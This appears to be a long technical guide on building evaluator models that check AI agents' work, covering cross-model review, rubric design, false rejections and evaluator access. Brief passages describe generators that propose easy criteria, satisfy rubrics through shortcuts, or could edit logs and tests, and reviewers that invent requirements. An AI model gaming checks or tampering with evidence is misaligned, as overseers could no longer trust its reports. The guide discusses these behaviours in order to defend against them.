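Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. In a pool of 15 models, errors were only slightly less correlated across model families than within them. On a mixed set of questions, the correlation was 0.46 across families and 0.53 within them, and on a harder set it was 0.38 across and 0.40 within.

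Models' confidence is also not a reliable way to detect errors they share. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

These results complicate Anthropic's condition, because another model may fail in the same way on the tasks that the generator cannot do reliably alone. But most of these experiments tested how models answer questions, and a model can sometimes detect a wrong answer even when it cannot produce the right one.

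### When a second model helps

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from checking in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They defined the gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's own accuracy. For the evaluator in the first section's table, the gain is 77% − 60% = 17 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it.

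Using a different model as the reviewer can also make the result worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and reviewed both their own and each other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and returned a final program. Hidden tests determined whether that program worked.

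| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When the models reviewed each other's programs, GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's and broke 13, while Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's and broke five. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, but GPT-5.5's review of its own work raised it by 12.9, so most of the improvement did not depend on a second model. The best result with a second model was no better than Claude's unreviewed work, which cost about half as much. The reviewer's ability seems to matter more here than its difference from the writer. The reviewer also rewrote the programs, so the results combine its skill at finding faults with its skill at repairing them.

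The main experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested only fault-finding. It reused the 30 artifacts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and added three reviewers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every artifact three times with the original request and three times without it. Including the four earlier conditions, there were 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 failed calls and the doubtful same-session run. The table gives the F1 scores for reviews in a fresh session.

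| Reviewer | With the original request | Artifact only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |

No other model reviewing alone scored significantly higher than Claude, so the case for a second model depends on combining reviews. In the first run, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts where all the calls succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was the better reviewer, not because it was a different model. The 56.7% result was also among the best for mixed pairs, since pairs from other runs found as little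 as 44.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 percentage points.

The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews missed 65 of the same errors, or 43% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, the overlap would have been about 36%, so by the formula given earlier their misses had a correlation of about 0.31. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar correlation in a quite different task.

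These totals count errors found but not false alarms, which also accumulate when a generator receives two lists. Fewer than a third of either model's findings matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real but unplanted defects. When false alarms are counted, the benefit of a second model depended on the material. On documents, every cross-model condition had a higher F1 (30% to 42%) than every same-model condition (17% to 25%). On code, GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the errors than Claude with the artifact alone (40% against 37%), but it also raised many more false alarms, with a precision of 36% against Claude's 47%.

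Some false positives arise because the reviewer's knowledge differs from the generator's. Based on a keyword search, 9% of the cross-model false positives had this cause, and most of those were claims that a tool or feature did not exist. Severity labels were little help in sorting false positives, because reviewers from other models marked 55% of theirs as major or critical, compared with 28% for Claude.

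Song also reanalysed an existing collection of model errors and found no detectable overall advantage in pairing different models. Wherever a mixed pair caught more errors, it also rejected more correct answers, as a stricter reviewer would. The case for a second model is strongest when it is at least as capable as the generator at the kind of work being checked, and when something can confirm its findings before the generator acts on them.

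### What to pass on and what to withhold

A reviewer who has not read the conversation may not know what the user wanted. Three of the four reviewers above did better without the original request, but this is weak evidence that they don't need it. Song did not test the differences for the Gemini models, and Claude's fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, were also visible in the artifact itself. A program that works but does something the user did not ask for may contain no such errors. If the volunteer form asked only for a name, an evaluator without the request would have no reason to look for an email address.

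Human reviewers check work against the request. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, found that the prompt given to a code-writing model helped developers verify that the code matched its intent.

The harness should give the evaluator the user's request in the user's own words, any later corrections, the specification and the artifact, but the evaluator does not need the whole conversation. If it gets the generator's summary of the conversation instead of the request, it also gets any misunderstanding in that summary, and even a different model will then judge the work against the wrong goal. A specification written by another agent, such as the planner in Anthropic's three-agent design, carries the same risk, and the evaluator can notice that the planner misread the request only by reading the request itself.

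The generator's reasoning is the main thing to withhold from an evaluator. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge answers with and without the reasoning that had produced them. They used 500 factual questions, of which the generator had answered only 23% correctly. Qwen3-14B caught 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 19% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more with the reasoning, 92% instead of 71%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 44%. When the reasoning came from a stronger generator, DeepSeek-V3.1, all the judges, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers. These judges could not look up the facts. An evaluator with tools might be harder to persuade, but it would also need the reasoning less.

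The harness should also withhold the generator's assessment of its own work, and it should withhold other reviewers' verdicts until the evaluator has reached one. Letting the generator explain its work seems to help little. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, second-round reviewers who saw the author's answers did not score significantly better than those who saw only the questions. In one pilot case, three of a reviewer's four new findings criticised the answers instead of the artifact, and an instruction to ignore the exchange reduced the problem only modestly.

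The generator's final report is an exception when the report itself needs checking, as it did for Yang and colleagues. A harness can keep the two jobs separate by having the evaluator judge the artifact before it sees the report.

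## Writing the evaluator's instructions

An evaluator that starts in a fresh context can read the user's request and the generator's output, but it can't learn from either how good the work has to be. The developer sets that standard in the rubric, and the rubric's wording affects both how many faults the evaluator catches and how much sound work it rejects.

### From a wish to a criterion

An evaluator can interpret a request for "good data" in many ways. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the service that produced the research brief on car charging, recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" (a CSV file is a table stored as plain text). Anyone can check this by opening the file. The evaluator scores each criterion separately, so vague criteria give noisy results.

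One way to spot a vague criterion is to ask whether two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict, as Anthropic recommends in its guidance on evaluating agents. The sample rubric in *Define outcomes*, for a spreadsheet that values a company from its expected future cash, contains both clear and vague criteria. Experts can agree on whether the long-term growth rate exceeds that of the economy. They can also agree on whether the spreadsheet states its growth assumptions, but they may disagree on whether those assumptions are "reasonable", which the same line requires. A numerical range would make that requirement easier to judge.

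Developers who cannot yet put their standard into words can start from an example. Anthropic suggests giving the model a piece of work known to be good, asking what makes it good, and turning the answer into criteria. But a rubric drawn from a single example may turn incidental features into requirements. Developers can also start from the corrections that people already make by hand. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* gives the example of rejecting any database change that drops a column without a step to fill in the replacement data. A general-purpose code checker would not contain that rule.

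### The web design experiment

Visual design is harder to evaluate, because opening the file does not settle whether a page looks good. In its March 2026 experiment, Anthropic had the evaluator judge whether a design followed stated principles instead of whether it was beautiful. An engineer wrote four criteria and gave them to both the generator and the evaluator.

| Criterion | What the evaluator judged | Weight |
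|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood | Heavier |
| Originality | Whether the page shows deliberate choices, as opposed to templates, defaults and signs of machine generation such as purple gradients over white cards | Heavier |
| Craft | Spacing, type hierarchy, colour harmony and contrast | Lighter |
| Functionality | Whether users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks | Lighter |

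The weights were higher for the criteria on which the generator, Claude, was weak. It already did well on craft and functionality, but its designs were bland. With equal weights, a competent but bland page would have earned half its marks for things Claude already did well.

The engineer calibrated the evaluator using a few example designs, each with a detailed score breakdown. The examples brought the evaluator's judgment closer to the engineer's taste and reduced score drift between iterations. In each iteration, the evaluator opened the page in a browser, moved around it, took screenshots, scored the four criteria and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or abandoned it for a different style. Each run took 5 to 15 iterations and up to four hours.

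Scores rose over the iterations, then levelled off with room left to improve. Later versions tended to be better as a whole, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The designs also grew more complex, and some changed abruptly. For a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished dark landing page by the ninth iteration. On the tenth, it discarded that page and built a 3D gallery where visitors moved between rooms through doorways.

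The rising scores are limited evidence of better design, because they came from the same evaluator whose criticism guided the revisions. They show that the generator met the criteria more fully, but the engineer preferred some middle versions, so meeting the criteria more fully does not always produce a better design. A harness that keeps only the last version may therefore discard the best one.

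The criteria also influenced the generator directly. Phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look, which the engineer had not intended. Even the first version of a page, made before any feedback, was noticeably better than one made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from the criteria themselves rather than from the evaluator's feedback. Anthropic does not report a run in which the generator had the criteria and revised its page equally often without outside criticism, so the evaluator's contribution is unclear. A developer deciding whether to pay for an evaluator should compare it with a generator that has the criteria but no evaluator.

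### Agreeing on what "done" means

When Anthropic moved from web pages to whole applications, the planner's specification was deliberately general, because a technical mistake in it would have spread to everything built on it. But a general specification doesn't define what a feature such as a video game's level editor must do. So before each sprint, a stage of work on one feature, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The generator then wrote the code. The agreement for the level editor contained 27 criteria, and the evaluator's bug reports were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation.

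Such an agreement prevents the generator from failing a criterion it could not have known about, and lets the evaluator correct a misunderstanding before the generator builds on it. But because the generator drafts its own test, it may propose easy criteria. If a lenient evaluator accepts them, the work can pass without meeting the user's need, so the evaluator should compare the proposal with the original request.

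The evaluator also scored each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and failed the sprint if any score fell below the threshold for that criterion. Averaging the scores could have hidden a serious fault. For example, an application that scored 3 out of 10 for functionality and 9 for everything else would average 7.5, which would pass if the required average were 7. A threshold of 6 on each criterion would fail it.

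Strict rules become risky as the number of criteria grows. Suppose a harness rejects work that fails any one of 27 criteria, and the evaluator wrongly fails each criterion 1% of the time, independently of the others. It will then reject sound work with probability

1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.24

A false-alarm rate of 1% per criterion becomes 24% for the whole sprint. A long checklist therefore needs either very reliable verdicts on each item or a rule about which failures block the work.

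After the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator's check to the end of the build. The evaluator still found missing functions by comparing the application with the planner's specification. In a music program, for instance, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the specification called for it. A separate agreement may be unnecessary when the specification is this concrete.

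### A rubric for a research brief

The rubric for the brief on fast charging, which Nowicki and Bhat published in full in May 2026, is much more specific than the task given to the writer agent. The task listed seven short topics, and the rubric gave the evaluator a requirement for each.

| Topic given to the writer | What the evaluator required |
|---|---|
| Capital cost | A dollar range for the installed cost of a charging stall or station |
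| Demand charges | A figure in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating cost |
| Break-even utilization | A threshold as a percentage or in kilowatt-hours per day |
| Subsidy programs | The name of a public funding program |
| Economics of a named operator | Net income or loss from its latest annual or quarterly report, cited to the filing itself |
| A sceptical source | A cited source arguing that the economics are unfavourable |
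| Hardware and installation costs | A breakdown or a ratio |

For every citation, the evaluator also had to check whether the page opened at the cited address, whether the quoted words appeared there exactly, and whether the quoted passage supported the claim. The last two checks catch different faults, since a writer can copy a sentence accurately and attach it to a claim it does not support.

The rubric also set the format of the feedback. The evaluator had to begin with a line giving the number of topics covered and citations verified, then write one bullet of at most one sentence for each failure. If a citation failed, the evaluator also had to explain in that bullet what to do about it. The evaluator's explanation matters because the writer has nothing else to work from when it revises. In the published run, the evaluator wrote paragraphs instead, but it named each failed item and the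 reason it failed.

The evaluator first rejected the draft because it lacked a demand-charge figure and cited a news article for the operator's loss. The writer then made six more searches and page fetches. It added a demand charge of $20 per kilowatt, or $9,600 a month for a 480-kilowatt station, and cited a document on the regulator's website for the charging company EVgo's 2024 net loss of $126.7 million.

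That document was an earnings press release, which EVgo had filed with the regulator as an attachment to a Form 8-K. The rubric required an annual or quarterly report and explicitly excluded press releases, so the evaluator rejected the brief again. The writer made seven more searches and fetches and replaced the citation with the income statement from EVgo's annual report. On the third pass the evaluator accepted all seven topics and all six citations. The whole run took about 13 minutes.

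Nowicki and Bhat regard the second rejection as the most instructive, because a document on the regulator's website would have satisfied the task as written. It is less clear how much the brief gained, since the extra round improved the source but left the loss figure unchanged at $126.7 million. The extra round is worthwhile if readers need the formal accounts, though the developer might have saved a round by giving the writer the same requirement at the start.

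In the third pass, the evaluator made the opposite error and accepted a quotation it should have rejected under the rubric's third check. The quotation, from the annual report, is only a table heading that gives the name of the statement, the currency unit and the dates. It contains no loss figure, so it does not support the claim by itself, even if the table below it does. Even when a detailed rubric makes an evaluator much stricter, it can still miss mistakes that a person would find by reading the final citations.

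### Evidence, shortcuts and exclusions

According to Nowicki and Bhat, the default way for an evaluator to fail is to approve everything. If it is told to check that a brief covers demand charges, it can find a paragraph on the subject and confirm that they are covered. If it is told to find the section and report the figure, it has to produce evidence. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a guide to configuring its automated reviewer, recommends a similar rule, that any claim about how code behaves must cite the file and line, so that the reviewer does not infer behaviour from a function's name.

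The evaluator's evidence must also be about the work under review, not its own rewrite of that work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave a coding agent (default model GPT-6.2 Astra) 300 short programs and permission to run them. The prompt asked for a verdict and, after a rejection, an explanation and a fix. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of these it ran only its own rewrite of the program. Such a run can show that the rewrite works without showing that the original was faulty. The agent caught all 157 faulty programs, but it also rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%). Telling the agent to run the original program on a specific failing input might have prevented some of these rejections.

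A rubric should define what counts as proof and leave the method to the evaluator. If it prescribes a command that turns out to be unavailable, the check may never happen, and nobody will notice. Nowicki and Bhat give this advice but do not fully follow it. Their rubric names the tool for fetching pages and counts a page as dead if it needs JavaScript to display, so a genuine source that any reader could open in a browser would fail.

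The generator should have the same freedom. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, since agents often find valid approaches the designers did not anticipate. Overly exact criteria can be just as damaging. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks for testing agents. An investigation found ambiguous tasks, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

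Developers also need to anticipate how a generator might satisfy a criterion without doing the work. A writer with a dead link could use a copy of the article from another site, so Nowicki and Bhat's rubric forbids substituting mirrors, reposts or search snippets for the cited page. Reading earlier outputs is probably the best way to find such shortcuts.

Evaluators also need instructions on what to ignore. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an early experiment that gave a model a code change and a rough prompt to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare now uses up to seven specialised reviewers, with instructions on what to report and what to leave out. For example, the security reviewer must report hard-coded passwords and openings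 for attackers to inject commands, but not theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions or problems in code that the change does not affect.

Anthropic's guide to its code reviewer suggests reporting at most five minor findings per review and giving only a count of the rest. It also recommends keeping the instructions short, because the most important rules have less effect in a long file. This limits how often a developer can respond to a mistake by adding a line to the prompt.

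Sometimes the evaluator lacks the information to decide. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents suggests letting it answer "Unknown" so that it does not invent a reason. The harness then needs a rule for handling those answers. Treating them all as rejections, as Sun and colleagues did when they scored their evaluator, raises the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's guidance also suggests using a separate judge for each aspect of the work.

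### Approving faulty work and rejecting sound work

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how lenient model judges are, using 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Language models wrote feedback on the programs, and 14 models judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

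Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever four judges objected caught 30.9%, while wrongly rejecting 4.5% of the valid feedback.

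Other experiments found the opposite problem. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program. The models often rejected programs labelled correct, and most did so more often with the longest prompt.

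Jin and Chen classified the reasons given in 4,190 of these rejections. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In another 14.1%, it had added a requirement that was not in the task. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer quote the part of the requirement that the program violates and give a concrete counterexample.

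Farrag's main experiment, from November 2026, repeated this study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It confirmed that asking for more raises false rejections, but also found that many of the programs labelled correct were faulty. In MBPP, one of the three program collections, the released checking code defined its tests but never ran them. Further checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit with stronger tests. The table shows the share of programs labelled correct that the reviewers rejected.

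| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, same labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, labels audited with stronger tests, Java programs added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, labels corrected with counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same labels, so the difference between them comes from changes in the models and the set-up. The remaining decline comes largely from better labels. The lowest figures may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Jin and Chen probably also classified some correct objections as mistaken.

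False rejections remain a problem with some current models. Farrag cites a 2026 test in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Stronger models seem to do better. With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct in the audited set, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The catch rates also differ. Farrag's reviewers caught about 99% of the faulty programs, while most of Jain and colleagues' judges caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Farrag used newer models, and the faults were concrete errors in short programs with written requirements. Judging feedback to a student requires understanding the program, the student's mistake and the proposed fix. Leniency and strictness depend on the task as well as the model, so a developer cannot rely on rates from someone else's experiment.

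Excessive strictness can damage the work, although Nowicki and Bhat argue that it only adds a round, whereas leniency leaves a bad version in place. Farrag ran the fixes that reviewers had proposed for programs still considered correct after the label corrections, and 35 of 121 (28.9%) failed the tests or did not run. Asking for explanations and fixes also has a benefit, because when reviewers correctly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. A harness could ask for a verdict first and request the explanation only after a rejection, though Farrag notes that this is untested.

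How strict the instructions should be also depends on how often the generator fails. At the corrected rates, an evaluator with the longest prompt would be wrong in about 12% of its rejections if 30 of 100 programs were faulty, and in about 35% if only 10 were. Instructions suited to a weak generator may therefore be too strict once a better one replaces it.

For individual findings, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh the benefit of a correct report against the cost of a wrong one. They describe OpenAI's code reviewer, which reports to human developers. If P is the probability that a finding is correct, S the cost it saves when correct, V the cost of checking it and F the harm from a false alarm, its expected value is

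P·S − V − (1 − P)·F

This is positive only if P exceeds (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A finding that would save an hour is worth reporting if it is more than 21% likely to be correct, but one that would save only 15 minutes must be more than 60% likely. A rubric can therefore require more certainty for minor faults than for serious ones.

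Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They could shift this balance by changing the reviewer's instructions, which ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. In an automatic loop, a false alarm mainly leads to unnecessary or harmful revisions, because the generator may act on every finding it receives.

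Cloudflare's review system is lenient in its overall verdict. It approves an otherwise clean change with comments if it finds a single warning, but blocks a change that has a critical finding or puts the running service at risk. In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews and made about 1.2 findings per review. Engineers overrode it on 288 of 48,095 proposed changes, or 0.6%. The low rate suggests that engineers rarely found wrongful blocks serious enough to bypass, although they may also have complied with mistaken objections. Cloudflare does not report how many faults the system missed.

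### Tuning against human judgment

An engineer at Anthropic tuned its application evaluator by hand, reading the logs for verdicts that differed from a person's and revising the prompt to address them. Early versions tested the applications superficially and missed subtle bugs, and the grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of revision. Even then the evaluator overlooked small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic does not report catch or false-alarm rates from before and after the tuning, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

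Whoever reads the logs has to include work that the evaluator accepted, because rejected work can reveal false alarms but not missed faults. User ratings can also help reduce false alarms, but users can't rate a fault that the evaluator didn't report. Anthropic's code reviewer, for example, attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each finding, and the company uses the totals to tune the reviewer. In an example from Anthropic's training material, a technical lead rates findings once a month and adjusts the limit on minor ones.

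A developer can measure both rates with a labelled set of outputs. Anthropic suggests starting a test of an agent with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and including cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. An evaluator's test set should therefore contain both faulty and sound outputs. The developer should set some of them aside while revising the prompt, because a prompt revised against all of them may fit those cases and fail on new ones.

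A small test set gives only a rough estimate. If an evaluator catches 24 of 30 faulty outputs, its measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 91%. Thirty faulty outputs are enough to expose an evaluator that approves nearly everything, but not to choose between two similar prompts.

Developers can create more test cases by deliberately damaging sound outputs. Farrag did this to test two models before using them to judge whether reviewers' explanations had identified the real fault in a program. The test contained 30 genuine explanations and 30 rewritten to blame an unrelated line, and both judges classified all 60 correctly. A judge that approved or rejected everything would have scored only 50%. Tsui's results on self-correction suggest that planted faults may be easier to detect than those a generator makes naturally, so a test set also needs real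 failures from the logs.

When the evaluator disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Farrag examined all 135 programs in the audited set that were labeled "correct" but that at least one reviewer had rejected when given the longest prompt. Of these, 39 were defective, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them. Softening the prompt to match the original labels would have made the evaluator more likely to accept real faults.

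The same labels provide the error rates for the correction to solo reliability given in the first section. Jain and colleagues made a similar correction with a small set of human labels. Their estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. The method assumes that each judge's error rates are similar across generators, so a developer who changes the generator should label some of the new outputs and measure the evaluator again.

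## What the evaluator can see and do

A rubric may require that every form entry reach the database, but an evaluator can check this only if it can read the database. Developers must decide which evidence the evaluator receives and what it may do to find more. These decisions limit how many errors it can catch, however good its instructions are.

### Five levels of access

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a personal-assistant agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. An evaluator that reads only this reply can judge little beyond its wording. The 51-event trace shows that the agent retrieved account data with an Amazon total of $1,832.48, while the state shows that the saved report gives the total as $1,147. Each figure looks plausible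 alone, so the evaluator has to compare the trace with the state to find the error. Only later account balances could show whether the report helps the user save.

| Access | Faults it can reveal | Faults that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Missing topics, contradictions, wrong format | False claims that sound plausible |
| Trace | Skipped steps, wrong order, failed tool calls, invented results | Writes that reported success but changed nothing |
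| State | Missing or wrong files, values and database rows | Missing permission, skipped checks, lucky guesses |
| Trace and state | Conflicts between what the agent did or reported and what exists | Sound-looking work that has no useful effect |
| Outcomes in the outside world | Changes that fail to help users, or harm them | Harms that the chosen measure does not count |

The trace matters most when a fault leaves the reply unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares judges that see only the outcome with judges that see each step, and points out that a judge must see the steps to catch such faults, whatever its instructions. But a judge that sees the steps can also penalise a harmless departure from the expected route. One rule in the paper required a fixed sequence of steps. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had used a wrong tool and flagged no clean runs, but it also flagged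 27 of 47 agent runs that the paper's main rule-based checker had passed.

Some tasks set requirements for how the agent works as well as for the result. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, gives a strict pass only if the agent reached the required outcome, had permission for each protected operation, used facts from sources it had confirmed, and did nothing prohibited. An agent that books the right appointment but sends the patient's records to the clinic without consent fails, though an evaluator that looked only at the final booking would pass it. *BABA-Bench* grades with fixed rules, and 134 further rules of conduct that would require judgment don't count toward the grade.

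Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, measured how an evaluator's errors vary with what it can access. Investment bankers judged 2,464 criteria on 24 banking tasks, for which agents had produced spreadsheets, slides and documents. A text-only judge that read the trace but could not open the files was wrong on 5.9% of criteria about specific values, which the trace usually records. On criteria about accounting logic, it was wrong on 16.2%, compared with 10.9% for Gandalf, an evaluator agent that opened the files. Opening the files hardly helped on criteria about visual presentation, where the text-only judge was wrong on 17.0% and Gandalf on 16.1%.

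A third evaluator, Archipelago, worked from a text version of the files the agent had changed. On the banking tasks it was almost as accurate as Gandalf: 10.3% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 9.2% of Gandalf's. On a second set of tasks, in which agents managed calendars, messages and bookings, Archipelago's error rate was 21.8% and Gandalf's was 5.3%. The judge that read only the trace was nearly as accurate as Gandalf on this second set, with an error rate of 7.6%, and it cost $1.43 for the whole set, compared with $7.68 for Gandalf. Reading the trace may therefore be enough when the work consists of tool calls whose results the trace records accurately.

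### Tools for collecting evidence

An evaluator can work only from the material it receives or use tools to look for more. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by having the same model judge the same work with and without tools. It contains 516 recorded runs on 155 tasks, in which agents answered questions from the web, changed files or a Postgres database, or edited office documents through a graphical interface. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

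| Work under judgment | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres database | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
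| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for both models. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored above every model that judged without them, including Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. The largest gains came on office documents, though those sets are small (the Word set has only 24 runs). More rounds of tool use improved the verdicts, but more reasoning did not reliably improve them. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high effort. A developer with a fixed budget should probably let the evaluator look at more evidence before paying for longer reasoning.

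The evaluator needs different tools to check different requirements. It can find a button that does nothing by clicking through the running program in a browser, but it needs a database query to confirm that an entry was saved and the cited page to confirm a quotation. In a large workbook, a short script can search every sheet and find error values that an evaluator reading only the first sheet would miss. Opening a spreadsheet in its own format also lets the evaluator tell a formula from a typed number that currently matches the formula's result, a difference that is often lost when software converts the file to text.

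Even for one kind of tool, the form of the evidence matters. When Shi and colleagues varied what the evaluator saw of the screen, screenshots alone worked best for Word documents. For spreadsheets, it worked best to combine screenshots with the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the items on the screen.

Extra tools add little if the evaluator already has the evidence it needs. Dücker and colleagues switched off Gandalf's access to the market-data and company-filing services that the banking agents had used, and found no measurable change in F1. The agents had already saved the data they retrieved in the folder that Gandalf inspected, and many criteria stated the expected value. When the prompt included guidance on banking conventions, the tools raised the cost of checking all 24 tasks by about $3.

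Evaluators that gather their own evidence go back at least to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested one on 55 AI development tasks and found it as reliable as the human baseline. A survey, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reports that this evaluator's verdicts matched human judgment about 90% of the time, compared with 60–70% for a text-only judge, and that it cost $30.58, compared with $1,297.50 for human evaluation. Later tests on other kinds of work were much less favourable. On the banking tasks, Dücker and colleagues found Agent-as-a-Judge wrong on 18.5% of criteria, twice Gandalf's rate.

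One likely reason is that the 2024 system follows a fixed series of steps that its developers designed for code, such as locating files and then reading them. Gandalf chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Two criteria that sound alike may require different files and checks, and a developer cannot plan all of these in advance.

### Protecting the work and the evidence

To test the volunteer form, the evaluator has to submit an entry, which adds a row to the database. If it does this on the live site, the organiser's list will include a fake volunteer, and anyone checking later may mistake that row for proof that the form works. An evaluator with permission to edit files could also repair a fault and then approve the repaired version. The evaluator should therefore not be able to change the work it judges.

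Dücker and colleagues' evaluator, Gandalf, starts only after the generator has finished. It works on a temporary copy of the files, runs under a separate user account with limited permissions, and has tools that cannot change the generator's work or the data in connected services. Shi and colleagues instead rebuild the final state by replaying the generator's recorded actions in a separate environment, so each evaluation has its own working system.

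A disposable copy suits the volunteer form better than strict read-only access, because the evaluator can submit entries and then discard the copy. But the copy must include the database as well as the code. It also has to cut off or replace outside services, or an evaluator that tests a "send" button may send a real email.

The generator should be unable to alter the evidence. If it can edit the log, the tests or the usage figures, a favourable record proves little. The harness should record the trace itself and keep it out of the generator's reach. Park and Choi tested whether agents can recognise real progress. They put the agent and the program that measured its results in separate containers, on networks with no route between them. The measuring program could read the agent's web page but not change it, and the agent could not reach the measurements.

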